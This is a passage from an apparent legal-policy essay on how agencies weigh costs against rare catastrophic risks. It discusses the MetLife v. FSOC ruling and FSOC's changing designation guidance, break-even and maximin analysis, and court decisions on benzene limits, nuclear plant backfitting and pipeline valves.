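In *Michigan*, the EPA could have considered cost later because it would have written the limits itself. After FSOC designates a company, a different agency, the Federal Reserve, decides how strictly to supervise it. If FSOC puts off the question of cost, neither agency will decide whether supervision is worthwhile at all. Kagan's approach might still support such a designation, because the Federal Reserve can consider cost when it tailors its standards to the company. But the case for leaving cost until later is weaker for FSOC than it was for the EPA.

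FSOC's argument would apply equally to the benefits of designation, which depend on the same unwritten standards as the costs. Collyer complained that FSOC had "assumed the upside benefits of designation" while leaving out the downside. If FSOC can predict that future supervision will make a company safer, it can also give a rough range for the expense, especially since the Act lists the subjects that the standards must cover.

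Even a wide range of cost estimates might be useful. Suppose FSOC thinks that designating an insurer would cost between $500 million and $2 billion a year, and that the insurer's collapse would do $500 billion of damage. If the chance of collapse is 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and supervision would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 10 to 40 percent, depending on its cost. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is only $250 million a year, and designation would cost more than it saved even if it made collapse impossible. The cost varies by a factor of four because the standards are unwritten, which matters less here than the twentyfold uncertainty about the chance of collapse.

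The dispute about cost is hard to separate from the dispute about how likely the company is to fail. FSOC told MetLife that a test based on likelihood would set "an unduly high and falsely precise threshold". Its worry about precision was reasonable, because financial firms often fail when few people expect it. But without some idea of the likelihood, FSOC could not have judged what the designation was worth, even if it had known the exact cost. An agency would have the same problem if it designated an AI model before writing the obligations that come with designation.

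### One ruling by one judge

FSOC appealed within days. Shearman's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Files Appeal to Metlife Decision* (2016) quotes Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew's complaint that the court "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted". Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, replied in The Washington Times (2016) that FSOC had imposed the requirements on itself. Scott is right about vulnerability, which FSOC had promised to assess, but the 2012 guidance did not commit FSOC to weigh cost.

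Lew also read the decision as requiring a formal cost-benefit analysis. Collyer did not go that far, because FSOC had refused to consider cost in any form. But she gave grounds for that reading by calling cost-benefit analysis "a central part of the administrative process". In a footnote, she also doubted whether several D.C. Circuit decisions were still good law after *Michigan*. FSOC had cited them for the principle that an agency need not do such an analysis unless Congress orders it, and one of them was the case on the CFTC's registration rule for mutual funds. Her doubt seems misplaced, since the majority in *Michigan* expressly declined to require a formal analysis.

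The D.C. Circuit never decided the question. FSOC dropped its appeal after the change of government in 2017, as CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) recounts, and the court's 2017 decision in the case concerned only which court documents should stay sealed. In its settlement with MetLife, FSOC maintained that the company's designation had been lawful. FSOC has separately rescinded its designations of the insurers AIG and Prudential and of the successor to GE's finance company, so none of the four companies is still designated.

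The cost ruling is weak precedent. A district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, so anyone who cites this one will have to persuade the next court that it was right. The opinion also rested on two other grounds, each enough to decide the case, and its reasoning on cost draws on guidance that FSOC has since replaced.

FSOC would still be unwise to ignore Collyer's ruling. The next designated company can choose where to sue, and a company based in Texas could sue there, with any appeal going to the Fifth Circuit. That court has reviewed the SEC's economic analyses strictly, so it might well go further than Collyer did.

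### Guidance that changes with the government

Because the courts have not settled these questions, FSOC has decided for itself, in each version of its guidance since 2012, whether to compare costs and benefits before it designates a company, whether to assess how likely the company is to get into distress, and how much damage counts as a threat.

| Guidance | Compare costs and benefits? | Assess likelihood of distress? | What counts as a threat |
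|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No commitment | Yes, as the court read it | "Significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 (proposed) | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The 2019 version gave companies more protection than the court had required. FSOC committed to designating a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs, and only after trying to address the danger through industry-wide rules on risky activities.

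Four years later, under a different administration, FSOC called these steps "inappropriate prerequisites" to using its power, as the law firm Davis Polk (2023) reports. *FSOC Requests Comments on Proposed Guidance for Designating Nonbank Financial Institutions* summarises the reasoning FSOC had given in its proposal that April. FSOC now read "risk-related" as referring to the risk a company poses to US financial stability, which excludes the company's own costs. It added that even if cost qualified, a mandatory cost-benefit analysis would not be "useful or appropriate".

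The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2023), a research group on financial regulation, objected that dropping the cost analysis was contrary to law. According to Davis Polk, FSOC responded when it made the guidance final in November that the MetLife decision did not bind other district courts, that the part of the decision about likelihood of distress had relied on guidance FSOC was now replacing, and that the judge had overlooked that FSOC never "deemed" cost an appropriate factor.

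The first answer is correct but doesn't establish who was right. The third, which Better Markets had made on appeal, is the strongest. It may also remain valid now that *Chevron* has been overruled, because FSOC can argue that Congress explicitly gave it the choice by writing "deems."

The second answer is only partly right. FSOC was entitled to withdraw its promise to assess vulnerability, and doing so removed one of the grounds for the cost ruling. But the factors Congress listed in section 113 include heavy borrowing and reliance on short-term funding, which make a company both more likely to fail and more dangerous if it does. FSOC therefore cannot remove the risk of failure from section 113 by rewriting its guidance.

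The U.S. Chamber of Commerce went further on likelihood in its comments, arguing that a company that is not vulnerable to distress could not threaten financial stability. This is a doubtful reading of the statute, because Congress asked whether distress at the company "could" pose a threat, and the collapse of even a very safe company could be disastrous. The Chamber's point is stronger as an argument about benefits, since stricter supervision of a company that will almost certainly never fail would prevent little harm.

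FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) took effect in January 2024, according to its official notice. It does not require FSOC to quantify the cost of a designation or to justify one by comparing its costs and benefits.

### What FSOC would have to measure under the 2026 proposal

FSOC voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose guidance that would largely return to the 2019 version, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), is the fullest statement so far of how an agency might weigh costs before it designates a firm.

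FSOC would designate a company only if the expected benefits to financial stability justified the expected costs. It would quantify the benefits and costs it could reasonably estimate, "using ranges, as appropriate", and drawing on any available data. Where it could not quantify an effect, it would explain why, consider the effect qualitatively, and try to judge how much it mattered. Sunstein's default is close to this. Masur and Posner would want more, because FSOC could still designate a company based on benefits it had described but not quantified.

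The costs would include those to the company, such as stress tests, examinations, extra capital and extra holdings of easily sold assets. FSOC would also consider costs to the wider economy, including whether designation would make credit or insurance scarcer or more expensive. It thinks this is unlikely in a market with many competitors. This analysis goes well beyond Collyer's reasoning, in which cost mattered because it might weaken the company.

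FSOC admits that it would not know the Federal Reserve's requirements when it did this analysis. Under its proposal, if a company mainly does the sort of business banks do, FSOC may assume that the Federal Reserve would impose something like its rules for bank groups with at least $250 billion in assets, and use the cost of those rules. The proposal does not say what to use for other companies. A life insurer such as MetLife invests its customers' premiums for decades and does not take deposits, so the bank rules are a poor guide to what supervising it would cost. FSOC asked the public which sources it should use for such estimates.

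The main benefit of designating a firm would be a less likely or milder financial crisis. FSOC mentions measures it might use, such as SRISK, which estimates how much new capital a firm would need to keep working normally in a severe crisis. FSOC might also compare the firm with similar companies in the past or with large banks. These measures can show that one firm is more dangerous than another, but they do not give the probability of a crisis or how far supervision would reduce it. Both are needed to compare the benefit with costs in dollars.

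FSOC would try to quantify the likelihood of distress where possible, using market prices and company accounts. It would assume a weak economy and general stress in the financial industry, which makes distress more likely than in an ordinary year. It would use the assessment to judge how much good a designation might do. It says it would not try to establish that distress was "reasonably likely", because the failure of financial companies is so unpredictable. This approach is a sensible answer to FSOC's 2014 complaint about false precision, since a small or uncertain probability would count against a designation without ruling it out.

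The higher threshold for designation could matter more than the comparison of costs and benefits. FSOC could designate a company only after finding a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, and it would compare costs and benefits only for companies that met this test. It would normally consider a single company only if existing regulators had failed to deal with the danger. Before designating the company, it would give the company or its regulators a chance to fix the problem, generally within 180 days.

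The proposal also came with an economic analysis, as the president's executive orders require. FSOC named the benefits of the new approach, chiefly a lower risk of instability and fewer needless designations, and conceded that the extra steps might delay action against a real threat. It put no dollar figure on any of this because financial stability policy "depends on low-frequency tail events", among other things that are hard to predict. It said only that it believed the benefits would justify the costs. This is reasonable for a change in procedure. It also shows how FSOC itself weighs the prevention of a rare disaster, and either FSOC or a designated company could quote it in court.

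Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club, opposes the proposal because it would make dangerous firms harder to designate. Nobody involved really disputes that effect, and the American Banker headline *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* describes it in much the same terms. Those involved disagree about whether designating too many firms or too few would be the worse mistake.

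There is little experience to draw on, because FSOC has designated no company since MetLife, either under the 2019 guidance or after it removed the cost-benefit test in 2023. The test therefore can't be the only thing preventing designations, and nobody has seen how FSOC would carry it out. An audit by the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee had not met in five years, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had selected no company for the committee to consider.

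The proposal does not appear to have become final by early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance still applies. On 15 July, FSOC discussed the public comments and, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the report of its next meeting on 29 September, lists votes on a budget and on minutes but none on the guidance.

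If FSOC adopts the proposal, a designated company will need the MetLife ruling on cost less. The new guidance would not be a binding rule, but FSOC acknowledges that it would have to admit and explain any departure from it. FSOC lost the MetLife case in 2016 largely because it had departed from its 2012 guidance without doing so. A company could therefore hold FSOC to its promise of a cost-benefit analysis even if the court thought Collyer had misread the statute. A later government could withdraw the promise, as FSOC did in 2023, but FSOC's own procedural rule would require public notice and a chance to comment first.

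## Whether the benefit of preventing a rare catastrophe can be estimated

FSOC put no dollar figure on the benefits of its 2026 proposal, partly because financial crises are so rare. If no agency can do better, the best estimate that Masur and Posner want is impossible, and Sunstein's exception for missing data would cover nearly every rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. But if a rough, defensible figure is available, an agency that describes the benefits only in words is avoiding the question of how large they are.

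The expected benefit of a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe is the size of the loss multiplied by how much the rule lowers its probability. The size of the loss is usually easier to estimate than the change in probability, even when the loss consists mostly of deaths. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance from the White House budget office that includes OIRA, reported that agencies typically valued a statistical life at $10 million to $12 million. It also warned that this value applies only to small changes in a person's risk of dying.

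A rare disaster can meet that condition. Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1% of the 340 million people in the United States. Each person's yearly risk of dying in it is one in a million, which adds up to 340 statistical deaths a year. At $11 million each, removing the risk would be worth about $3.7 billion a year, before counting any damage to the economy. The 1 in 10,000 probability is the number most open to challenge. The method is less useful for a disaster that would end a society, because what people pay to reduce their own risk leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

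### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis lets an agency postpone estimating that probability. Let C be what a rule costs each year and L the loss from the catastrophe. Let p₀ be the probability of the catastrophe in a given year without the rule, and p₁ the probability with it. The rule lowers the expected loss from p₀ × L to p₁ × L, so its expected benefit is (p₀ − p₁) × L a year. The rule is worth its cost if

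(p₀ − p₁) × L ≥ C, or equivalently p₀ − p₁ ≥ C/L.

The agency therefore needs only C and L to work out how far the rule must lower the yearly probability.

In his 2017 article, Sunstein imagined a $600 million rule that reduces the risk of a financial crisis by an amount nobody can quantify. He thought the agency should ideally run a break-even analysis, but he would not have courts require one, because a crisis does so much damage. He did not give the calculation, but in his 2015 essay *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he supposed that experts put the cost of a crisis between $500 billion and $10 trillion. If the $600 million is a yearly cost and a crisis costs $10 trillion, then to break even the rule must lower the yearly probability of a crisis by $600 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.00006, or 0.006 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one crisis in about 16,700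 years.

The required reduction depends heavily on the assumed loss. The table adds three other figures that Sunstein mentions, from $150 billion to $51 trillion.

| Loss from a crisis | Reduction needed each year | Share of the risk, if a crisis has a 1 in 50 chance each year | Share of the risk, if the chance is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 0.4 percentage points | 20% | Impossible |
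| $500 billion | 0.12 | 6% | Impossible |
| $3 trillion | 0.02 | 1% | 20% |
| $10 trillion | 0.006 | 0.3% | 6% |
| $51 trillion | 0.0012 | 0.06% | 1.2% |

In the entries marked "impossible," the rule would have to remove more risk than exists. An agency still needs at least a rough estimate of p₀, the existing risk, to know whether the required reduction is modest or absurd.

Analysts can also easily confuse a percentage of the risk with a percentage point. Sunstein writes that a rule costing up to $2 billion passes if it reduces the risk of a crisis costing at least $150 billion "by one percent". The break-even reduction is about 1.3 percentage points, or 1 in 75, a figure he uses a little later. If the yearly risk is 1 in 50, one percent of that risk is only 0.02 percentage points, which would be worth $30 million a year.

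The main limit of break-even analysis is that it calculates how much a rule must reduce a risk to justify its cost, but not how much the rule actually reduces it. A useless rule and an effective one have the same break-even point if they cost the same and address the same loss. When the loss is enormous, the required reduction becomes so small that no one could observe whether the rule had achieved it, and an agency may be tempted to assume that the rule is likely to achieve it because it is small.

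Judges or OIRA could check for exaggerated claims of risk reduction by adding up the claims for several rules. If 400 rules cost $600 million each, and agencies claim that each rule cuts the yearly risk of a $10 trillion crisis by 0.006 percentage points, the claimed cuts total 2.4 percentage points. If the yearly risk was only 2% to begin with, some of the claims must be false.

The method is better at exposing bad rules. Sunstein gives the example of a $2 billion rule meant to prevent an event that would cost between $5 billion and $20 billion. Even if the event would cost $20 billion, the rule would need a 1 in 10 chance of preventing it to justify its cost. An agency that can't defend an effect that large should drop the rule.

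### How agencies have used the method

The Justice Department's 2012 rule against rape in prisons is Sunstein's main example. The rule cost about $500 million a year. The department used surveys of what the public would pay to value preventing one rape at about $310,000. Values based on court awards were higher, at $480,000 for an adult victim and $670,000 for a juvenile. The department didn't predict how many rapes the rule would prevent, but calculated that preventing 1,671 a year would justify the cost. It estimated that about 260,000 were happening, so preventing fewer than 1 in 150 would be enough.

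The argument is persuasive because the department had an estimate of the existing harm, and the rule had to prevent only a tiny share of that harm to justify its cost. An opponent would have had to argue that the rule would do almost nothing.

The same department used the method when it set standards for access to buildings. One requirement covering toilet rooms whose doors open outwards cost $32.6 million a year, and the department expected people with disabilities to use the rooms 677 million times a year. The benefits would therefore equal the cost if they valued the added safety and independence at just under 5 cents a visit. For rooms whose doors open inwards, the figure was $2.20. A reader can judge whether access is worth at least these amounts, although the method doesn't estimate its actual value.

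Agencies sometimes justify a rule partly by benefits they haven't monetised. When the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in cars in 2014, it estimated costs of $546 million to $620 million and monetised benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It relied on other benefits to make up the difference, including sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. Sunstein suggested in 2017 that the department could have closed most of the gap by valuing easier driving at $30 a car. Readers can check an assumption like this only if it is written down, and checking this one reveals an arithmetic error. He multiplied $30 by 60,000 cars and got $180 million, but the correct product is $1.8 million. Reaching $180 million would take six million cars.

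For counter-terrorism rules, the Department of Homeland Security can estimate what it costs to screen passengers or cargo, but it has no reliable count of the attacks that would have happened without screening. It has often responded with a break-even analysis, which calculates how often a rule would have to prevent an attack of a given size to justify its cost. If a rule costs $300 million a year and an attack would do $3 billion of damage, the rule must prevent one attack every ten years to break even.

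Officials can compare that figure with the record of attempted attacks, but the comparison is weaker than the one for prisons because terrorists choose their targets. If screening keeps a bomber off an aircraft and he attacks a train instead, the rule has prevented an attack on an aircraft without saving $3 billion. The rule may also deter people whose plans never come to light. The break-even figure is the same whether the rule diverts attackers or deters them, so the department still needs evidence about how attackers behave.

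### What Circular A-4 says

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis, which it also calls threshold analysis, when an agency can't quantify important benefits or costs. It treats the result as one aid to judgement and does not tell agencies to regulate whenever a rule could plausibly break even.

The 2003 version of the circular gives less help when the probability of a harm is unknown. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes this as a major blind spot in cost-benefit analysis and calls the circular's guidance on it vague. The circular also leaves much to an agency's "professional judgment". Sunstein calls this emphasis "not the most helpful aspect" of an otherwise valuable document. He compares such judgment to that of the old baseball scouts in *Moneyball*, who trusted their instincts and did worse than the statisticians. He also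 notes that financial regulators relied on professional judgment, mostly without disciplined analysis, in the years before the 2008 crisis.

OMB proposed a revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023 and completed it that November. Hay and Xie (2023) write in *Circular A-4* that the draft revised and expanded the treatment of uncertainty, among other parts. In the revision, OMB suggested that an agency could show how much a rule would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe to be worth its cost.

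It also showed what to do when two numbers are missing. In OMB's example, a rule prevents illness that keeps people away from work or school, but the agency knows neither how effective the rule will be nor what a missed day costs. The rule breaks even at $50 per missed day if it is fully effective, $100 if it is 50% effective, and $500 if it is 10% effective. The agency can put these combinations in a grid and argue about which are realistic. An agency facing a possible catastrophe could do the same with the size of the loss and the reduction in its probability.

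The revised circular lasted about fifteen months. In a January 2025 order on deregulation, the White House (2025) told OMB to revoke it and reinstate the September 2003 version, which appears to still govern agencies' analyses. Agencies can still use break-even analysis, but the 2003 version lacks the passages that encouraged them to apply it to catastrophes.

OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out the same duties for independent agencies such as the SEC, which came under OIRA's review that year. It is less clear whether their staff can carry out such analyses well. *Guidance Is Not Enough* argues that commenters on the 2023 draft focused on its wording and neglected the training and resources that good analysis requires.

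### The dispute over financial rules

Applying this guidance to financial regulators revived an old argument, which is sharpest over rules meant to prevent a crisis. Most financial rules do not concern catastrophes, and agencies can often analyse them in the ordinary way.

John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, tested the idea on real rules in case studies published in 2015. One covered section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. To value it, an analyst has to estimate how much fraud hurts people outside the company and how much fraud the rule prevents. The analyst must also choose a baseline, allow for compliance costs that differ between firms and change over time, and work out whether the rule discourages useful activity. Coates also studied the rule on mutual fund boards that the D.C. Circuit sent back in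 2005, and higher capital requirements for banks. To value the capital requirements, the analyst needs to know what a financial crisis costs.

Coates concluded that fully quantifying the effects of such rules could produce only "guesstimates". He preferred "conceptual analysis", in which an agency describes how a rule could help or harm and identifies what it would need to measure. He thought this would also encourage academics to do the missing research.

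Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, made a more fundamental objection in 2014. He argued that a chemical's toxicity is a fact of nature that stays the same when the EPA regulates it, but the financial system is a human construction, and "rules will create a new financial system". If a rule makes bank lending more expensive, for example, borrowers may turn to firms the rule doesn't cover, and figures for the old system may be a poor guide to the new one. Cochrane (2014) similarly argues in *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* that environmental rules usually target a simple action such as releasing a pollutant, while the effects of financial rules depend on how people, markets and politicians react.

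Sunstein replies that people adapt to other rules too. When cars use less fuel, each mile costs less and people drive more, and agencies include an estimate of that effect in their analysis of fuel economy standards. This answers Gordon's claim in principle, but analysts can study how millions of drivers respond to fuel prices, and they have no comparable evidence about how a whole financial system will respond to a new rule.

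Eric Posner (Masur's co-author) and the economist Glen Weyl argued in 2014 that cost-benefit analysis suits financial regulation better than health or environmental regulation, because the data are better and the gains and losses are already in money, so agencies don't have to put a value on life. They thought economists could readily agree that a crisis costs between 1% and 20% of national output, which was then about $150 billion to $3 trillion, and they recommended using $1 trillion to $2 trillion. With that recommended range, Sunstein's $600 million rule would have to lower the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points to break even.

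Supporters of rough numbers argue, in part, that having no numbers is worse. An agency that decides how much capital banks must hold has decided what safety is worth, whether or not it gives a figure. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agencies' explanations before President Reagan's 1981 order were full of "unilluminating boilerplate", and it was hard to tell why they had chosen one standard over a stricter or looser one.

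These arguments support estimating the size of the loss, but Coates and Gordon have a stronger case about how much a given rule reduces the probability of that loss. Agreeing that a crisis costs $1 trillion doesn't help an agency determine whether a new reporting requirement makes one less likely by 0.06 percentage points, by a tenth of that, or not at all.

Sunstein suggests that financial regulators may now be where environmental regulators were in the 1970s, when cost-benefit analysis also seemed impossibly difficult. But air pollution harms large numbers of people every year, so researchers can compare cities and see what happens after a rule takes effect. Severe financial crises are much rarer. Economists can get more evidence by studying many countries over long periods, as Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff did, but the crises they find happened under different laws and in different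 kinds of markets.

How useful that evidence is depends on the rule. Capital requirements address the danger directly, because capital absorbs losses. An analyst can use banks' losses in past crises to estimate how many banks would have survived with more capital. The estimate will be rough, but critics can test it. The CFTC's registration rule for mutual funds worked less directly, because officials would still have to notice a danger in the information, respond in time and choose the right response. An estimate of that rule's benefit would require little more than a guess at each step.

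Hall (2025), in *The Trump Administration Seeks to Paralyze Agencies*, a report for Better Markets, calls quantitative cost-benefit analysis of financial rules "unworkable" and inaccurate. He says the industry has demanded it for decades to delay and weaken regulation. His suspicion about motives may be justified, but it does not show that an estimate is worthless, and it is a better argument against making each rule depend on one.

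### When the worst outcomes dominate the average

The calculations so far treat the loss as a single number, but losses from the same kind of event may vary widely. An agency would therefore have to multiply each possible loss by the reduction in its probability and add up the results. Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 article on catastrophic climate change that the most extreme outcomes could dominate such a sum.

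That depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. In one case in the table, the probability falls a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in the loss, and in the other it falls only fivefold.

| Loss | Yearly probability, falling fast | Expected loss | Yearly probability, falling slowly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
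| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 500 | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.1 billion | 1 in 2,500 | $40 billion |

An analyst can ignore losses above $100 trillion without much error if the probability of a loss falls quickly as its size increases. If the probability falls slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail, each larger loss adds twice as much to the total as the one before, so the total depends on the largest loss she includes.

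In Weitzman's model of climate change, two assumptions together make the expected benefit of even a small precaution infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". The first is that scientists have limited evidence about how far the planet will warm. An analyst who is unsure about the spread of possible outcomes, as well as their average, has to give more weight to the extremes. The second is that losing a dollar hurts more when people are poor, so a disaster that destroyed most of what a society consumes would do more harm than its dollar value suggests. In the model, that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

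William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, objected that this result requires both a fat enough tail and an unlimited aversion to ruin. People don't behave as if they had such an aversion, since they accept tiny risks of death for small rewards, and governments spend only modest sums watching for asteroids. Robert Pindyck, an MIT economist, pointed out that a cap on the harm makes the expected benefit finite, and that even a thin-tailed risk can then justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

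Weitzman accepted that capping the loss makes the estimate finite, but observed that the estimate then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap. Break-even analysis has the same weakness. If one expert caps the loss at $10 trillion and another at $1,000 trillion, the reductions in risk needed to justify the same rule differ by a factor of a hundred, and no record of past events will show which expert is right.

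Pindyck and Ian Martin later identified another difficulty. A society faces many possible catastrophes, and every precaution leaves it with less to spend on the others. They showed that it can be right to leave some catastrophes unaddressed even if preventing each one would be worthwhile on its own, which an agency will miss if it assesses one rule at a time.

Agencies often calculate benefits only for a typical crisis, and Weitzman's argument still shows that this may leave out most of a rule's value. The objections to his argument show why an agency also shouldn't base its estimate entirely on the most extreme case. It could calculate the benefit with and without the extreme losses, so that readers can see whether the case for the rule depends on them.

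### Acting on the worst case

Sunstein also asks what a regulator should do when even break-even analysis doesn't help. The regulator could refuse to act without reliable evidence that a rule will do more good than harm, which is close to Masur and Posner's usual rule. Sunstein objects that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". People sensibly buy insurance, for example, against events they don't expect.

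He is equally wary of a general principle of precaution, because rules can create risks as well as remove them. For instance, a strict ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer may take away medicines that people with asthma need.

Sunstein gives more credit to maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulating is a large bill and the worst result of not regulating is a financial meltdown, an agency following maximin would regulate. He wrote in 2015 that this "might ultimately be right" where an agency can't assign probabilities. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argued more fully for using maximin when probabilities can't be assigned, the worst outcome is catastrophic and preventing it does not cost too much.

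Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, needs a condition that precautions not cost too much. Taken literally, the rule would have an agency spend $5 trillion to remove any chance, however small, of losing $10 trillion. It would also approve one expensive precaution after another, and Sunstein worries that each might contribute very little. But to decide that a precaution costs too much, an agency needs some sense of how likely the disaster is, and it has already said it cannot estimate that.

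A milder version, alpha-maximin, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. Suppose the $600 million rule would eliminate the danger, and that without it the worst outcome is a $10 trillion loss and the best is no loss. The rule scores better if the agency gives the worst outcome a weight of more than 0.00006, which is also the break-even probability. The agency still has to defend the weight it chooses, even if it describes that weight as a measure of caution.

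Sunstein suggests that regulators use maximin if they have to decide without better information, while working to get the information that would make it unnecessary. Bank regulators can simulate severe losses and study near misses. They may then learn how much a safeguard would help in a crisis, even if they never learn precisely how often crises occur.

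## What courts have required of rules against rare disasters

Courts have seldom reviewed a rule against a disaster that has never happened. The closest decisions concern harms that are rare or hard to observe but have left some record, such as leukaemia from low doses of benzene, accidents at nuclear plants and ruptures of gas pipelines. Agencies lost most of these cases, but usually because of mistakes that had little to do with the difficulty of estimating rare harms.

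### The benzene case

Benzene, a liquid used to make plastics and other chemicals, can cause leukaemia in people who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 OSHA, the workplace safety agency, cut its limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. The studies linking benzene to leukaemia mostly concerned workers exposed to far more than 10 ppm. ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), a summary for environmental lawyers, calls the evidence of harm at 10 ppm "sketchy at best".

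OSHA did not estimate how many deaths the new limit would prevent. Under its general policy on substances that cause cancer, it assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as was feasible. It estimated that the limit would cost $266 million for equipment, between $187 million and $205 million to run the programme in the first year, and $34 million a year after that.

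The Occupational Safety and Health Act defines a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The Fifth Circuit took those words to require a reasonable relationship between benefits and costs, and struck down the limit on benzene exposure. The Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), but did not settle whether the Act required such a relationship. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, which had the support of only four justices.

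Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that benzene posed a "significant" risk at the old limit before it could impose a stricter one. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He left OSHA to decide in the first instance where to draw the line between these odds, which differ by a factor of a million. OSHA has since treated a one-in-a-thousand risk of death over a working life as significant.

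The U.S. Supreme Court placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. This meant showing that the odds of getting leukaemia were probably high enough to matter, not that a worker would probably get it. OSHA did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability. Where reputable scientists supported a cautious assumption, the agency could adopt it, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection". OSHA lost because it had not tried to make a finding of significant risk. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

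The ruling delayed the lower limit until 1987, when OSHA adopted 1 ppm again, this time with estimates of the leukaemia risk at each level.

Stevens's examples are a poor guide to catastrophes because they describe the odds that one person faces. A disaster that exposes everyone in the United States to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year has an expected toll of 340 deaths a year. Yet over a working life of 45 years, each person's risk is only about 1 in 22,000, well below the level OSHA treats as significant. An agency would have to argue that a small individual risk is significant when everyone faces it at once. With no past events to count, it would also struggle to show that the risk was more likely than not as high as it claimed. Its best hope would be its freedom to use cautious assumptions that reputable experts share.

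### Adequate protection at nuclear plants

Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a different threshold in section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires it to ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. A reactor accident can make a large area uninhabitable, but by the mid-1980s the worst accident at an American commercial plant was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which released little radiation.

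*Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* was about backfitting, a term the D.C. Circuit used for orders to change the design, equipment or operation of a plant that already has a licence. Under its 1985 rule, the NRC would normally order such a change only if it made the plant substantially safer and the extra safety justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never allows the commission to consider cost.

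The court agreed only in part. It held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. But another section of the Act allows the NRC to reduce danger beyond that level, and it may consider cost when it does so. The court vacated the 1985 rule because the rule left unclear whether cost could also affect what counts as adequate protection.

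The revised rule of 1988 removed the ambiguity. The NRC describes it as excluding cost whenever the commission ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection, or makes a plant comply with existing requirements. The same advocacy group sued again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, as ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) records. The group had complained that the NRC never defined adequate protection, but the judges let the commission do so case by case.

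The judges did not make the NRC state the probability of a meltdown in either decision, and they accepted that adequate protection leaves some risk. An agency with such a statute can require a safeguard against a rare disaster without showing that it is worth the money, provided it can explain why protection would be inadequate without it. The NRC did this in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, when it ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power caused by an extreme natural event. It justified the order as necessary for adequate protection.

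This arrangement gives the agency a good deal of control over whether it must justify a safeguard's cost. Cost is irrelevant if the agency classes the safeguard as part of adequate protection, but if it classes the same safeguard as an improvement on adequate protection, it must show that the improvement justifies the cost. A court can review that classification but has little basis for judging it without a definition of adequate protection.

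### Valves for ruptured pipelines

The pipeline safety laws are much stricter about cost. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) may issue a standard "only upon a reasoned determination" that the standard's benefits justify its costs. It must publish a cost-benefit assessment with the proposed rule, submit the assessment to a committee of experts and the public, and consider costs and benefits again in the final rule.

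In 2010 a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 51 and destroyed or damaged more than 100 homes, and it took 95 minutes to stop the gas. Federal investigators found that valves that close automatically or by remote control could have limited the property damage. In 2011 Congress told PHMSA to require these valves, if appropriate, on new transmission pipelines, which carry gas or oil over long distances.

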